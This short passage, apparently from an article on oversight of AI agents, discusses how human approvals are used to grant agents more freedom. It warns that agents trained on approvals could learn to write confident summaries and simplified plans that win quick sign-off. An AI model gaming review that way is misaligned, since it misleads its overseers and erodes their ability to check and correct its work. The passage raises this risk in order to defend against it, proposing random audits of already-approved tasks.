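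The experts who met in Singapore also suggest relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. An organisation can't judge reliability from past approvals if nobody read what they were approving. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may train agents on users' approvals. The agents could then learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that people approve quickly, which would make later reviews even less careful. Before giving an agent more freedom, an organisation could have someone thoroughly check a random sample of the agent's finished work, including tasks a reviewer has already approved.
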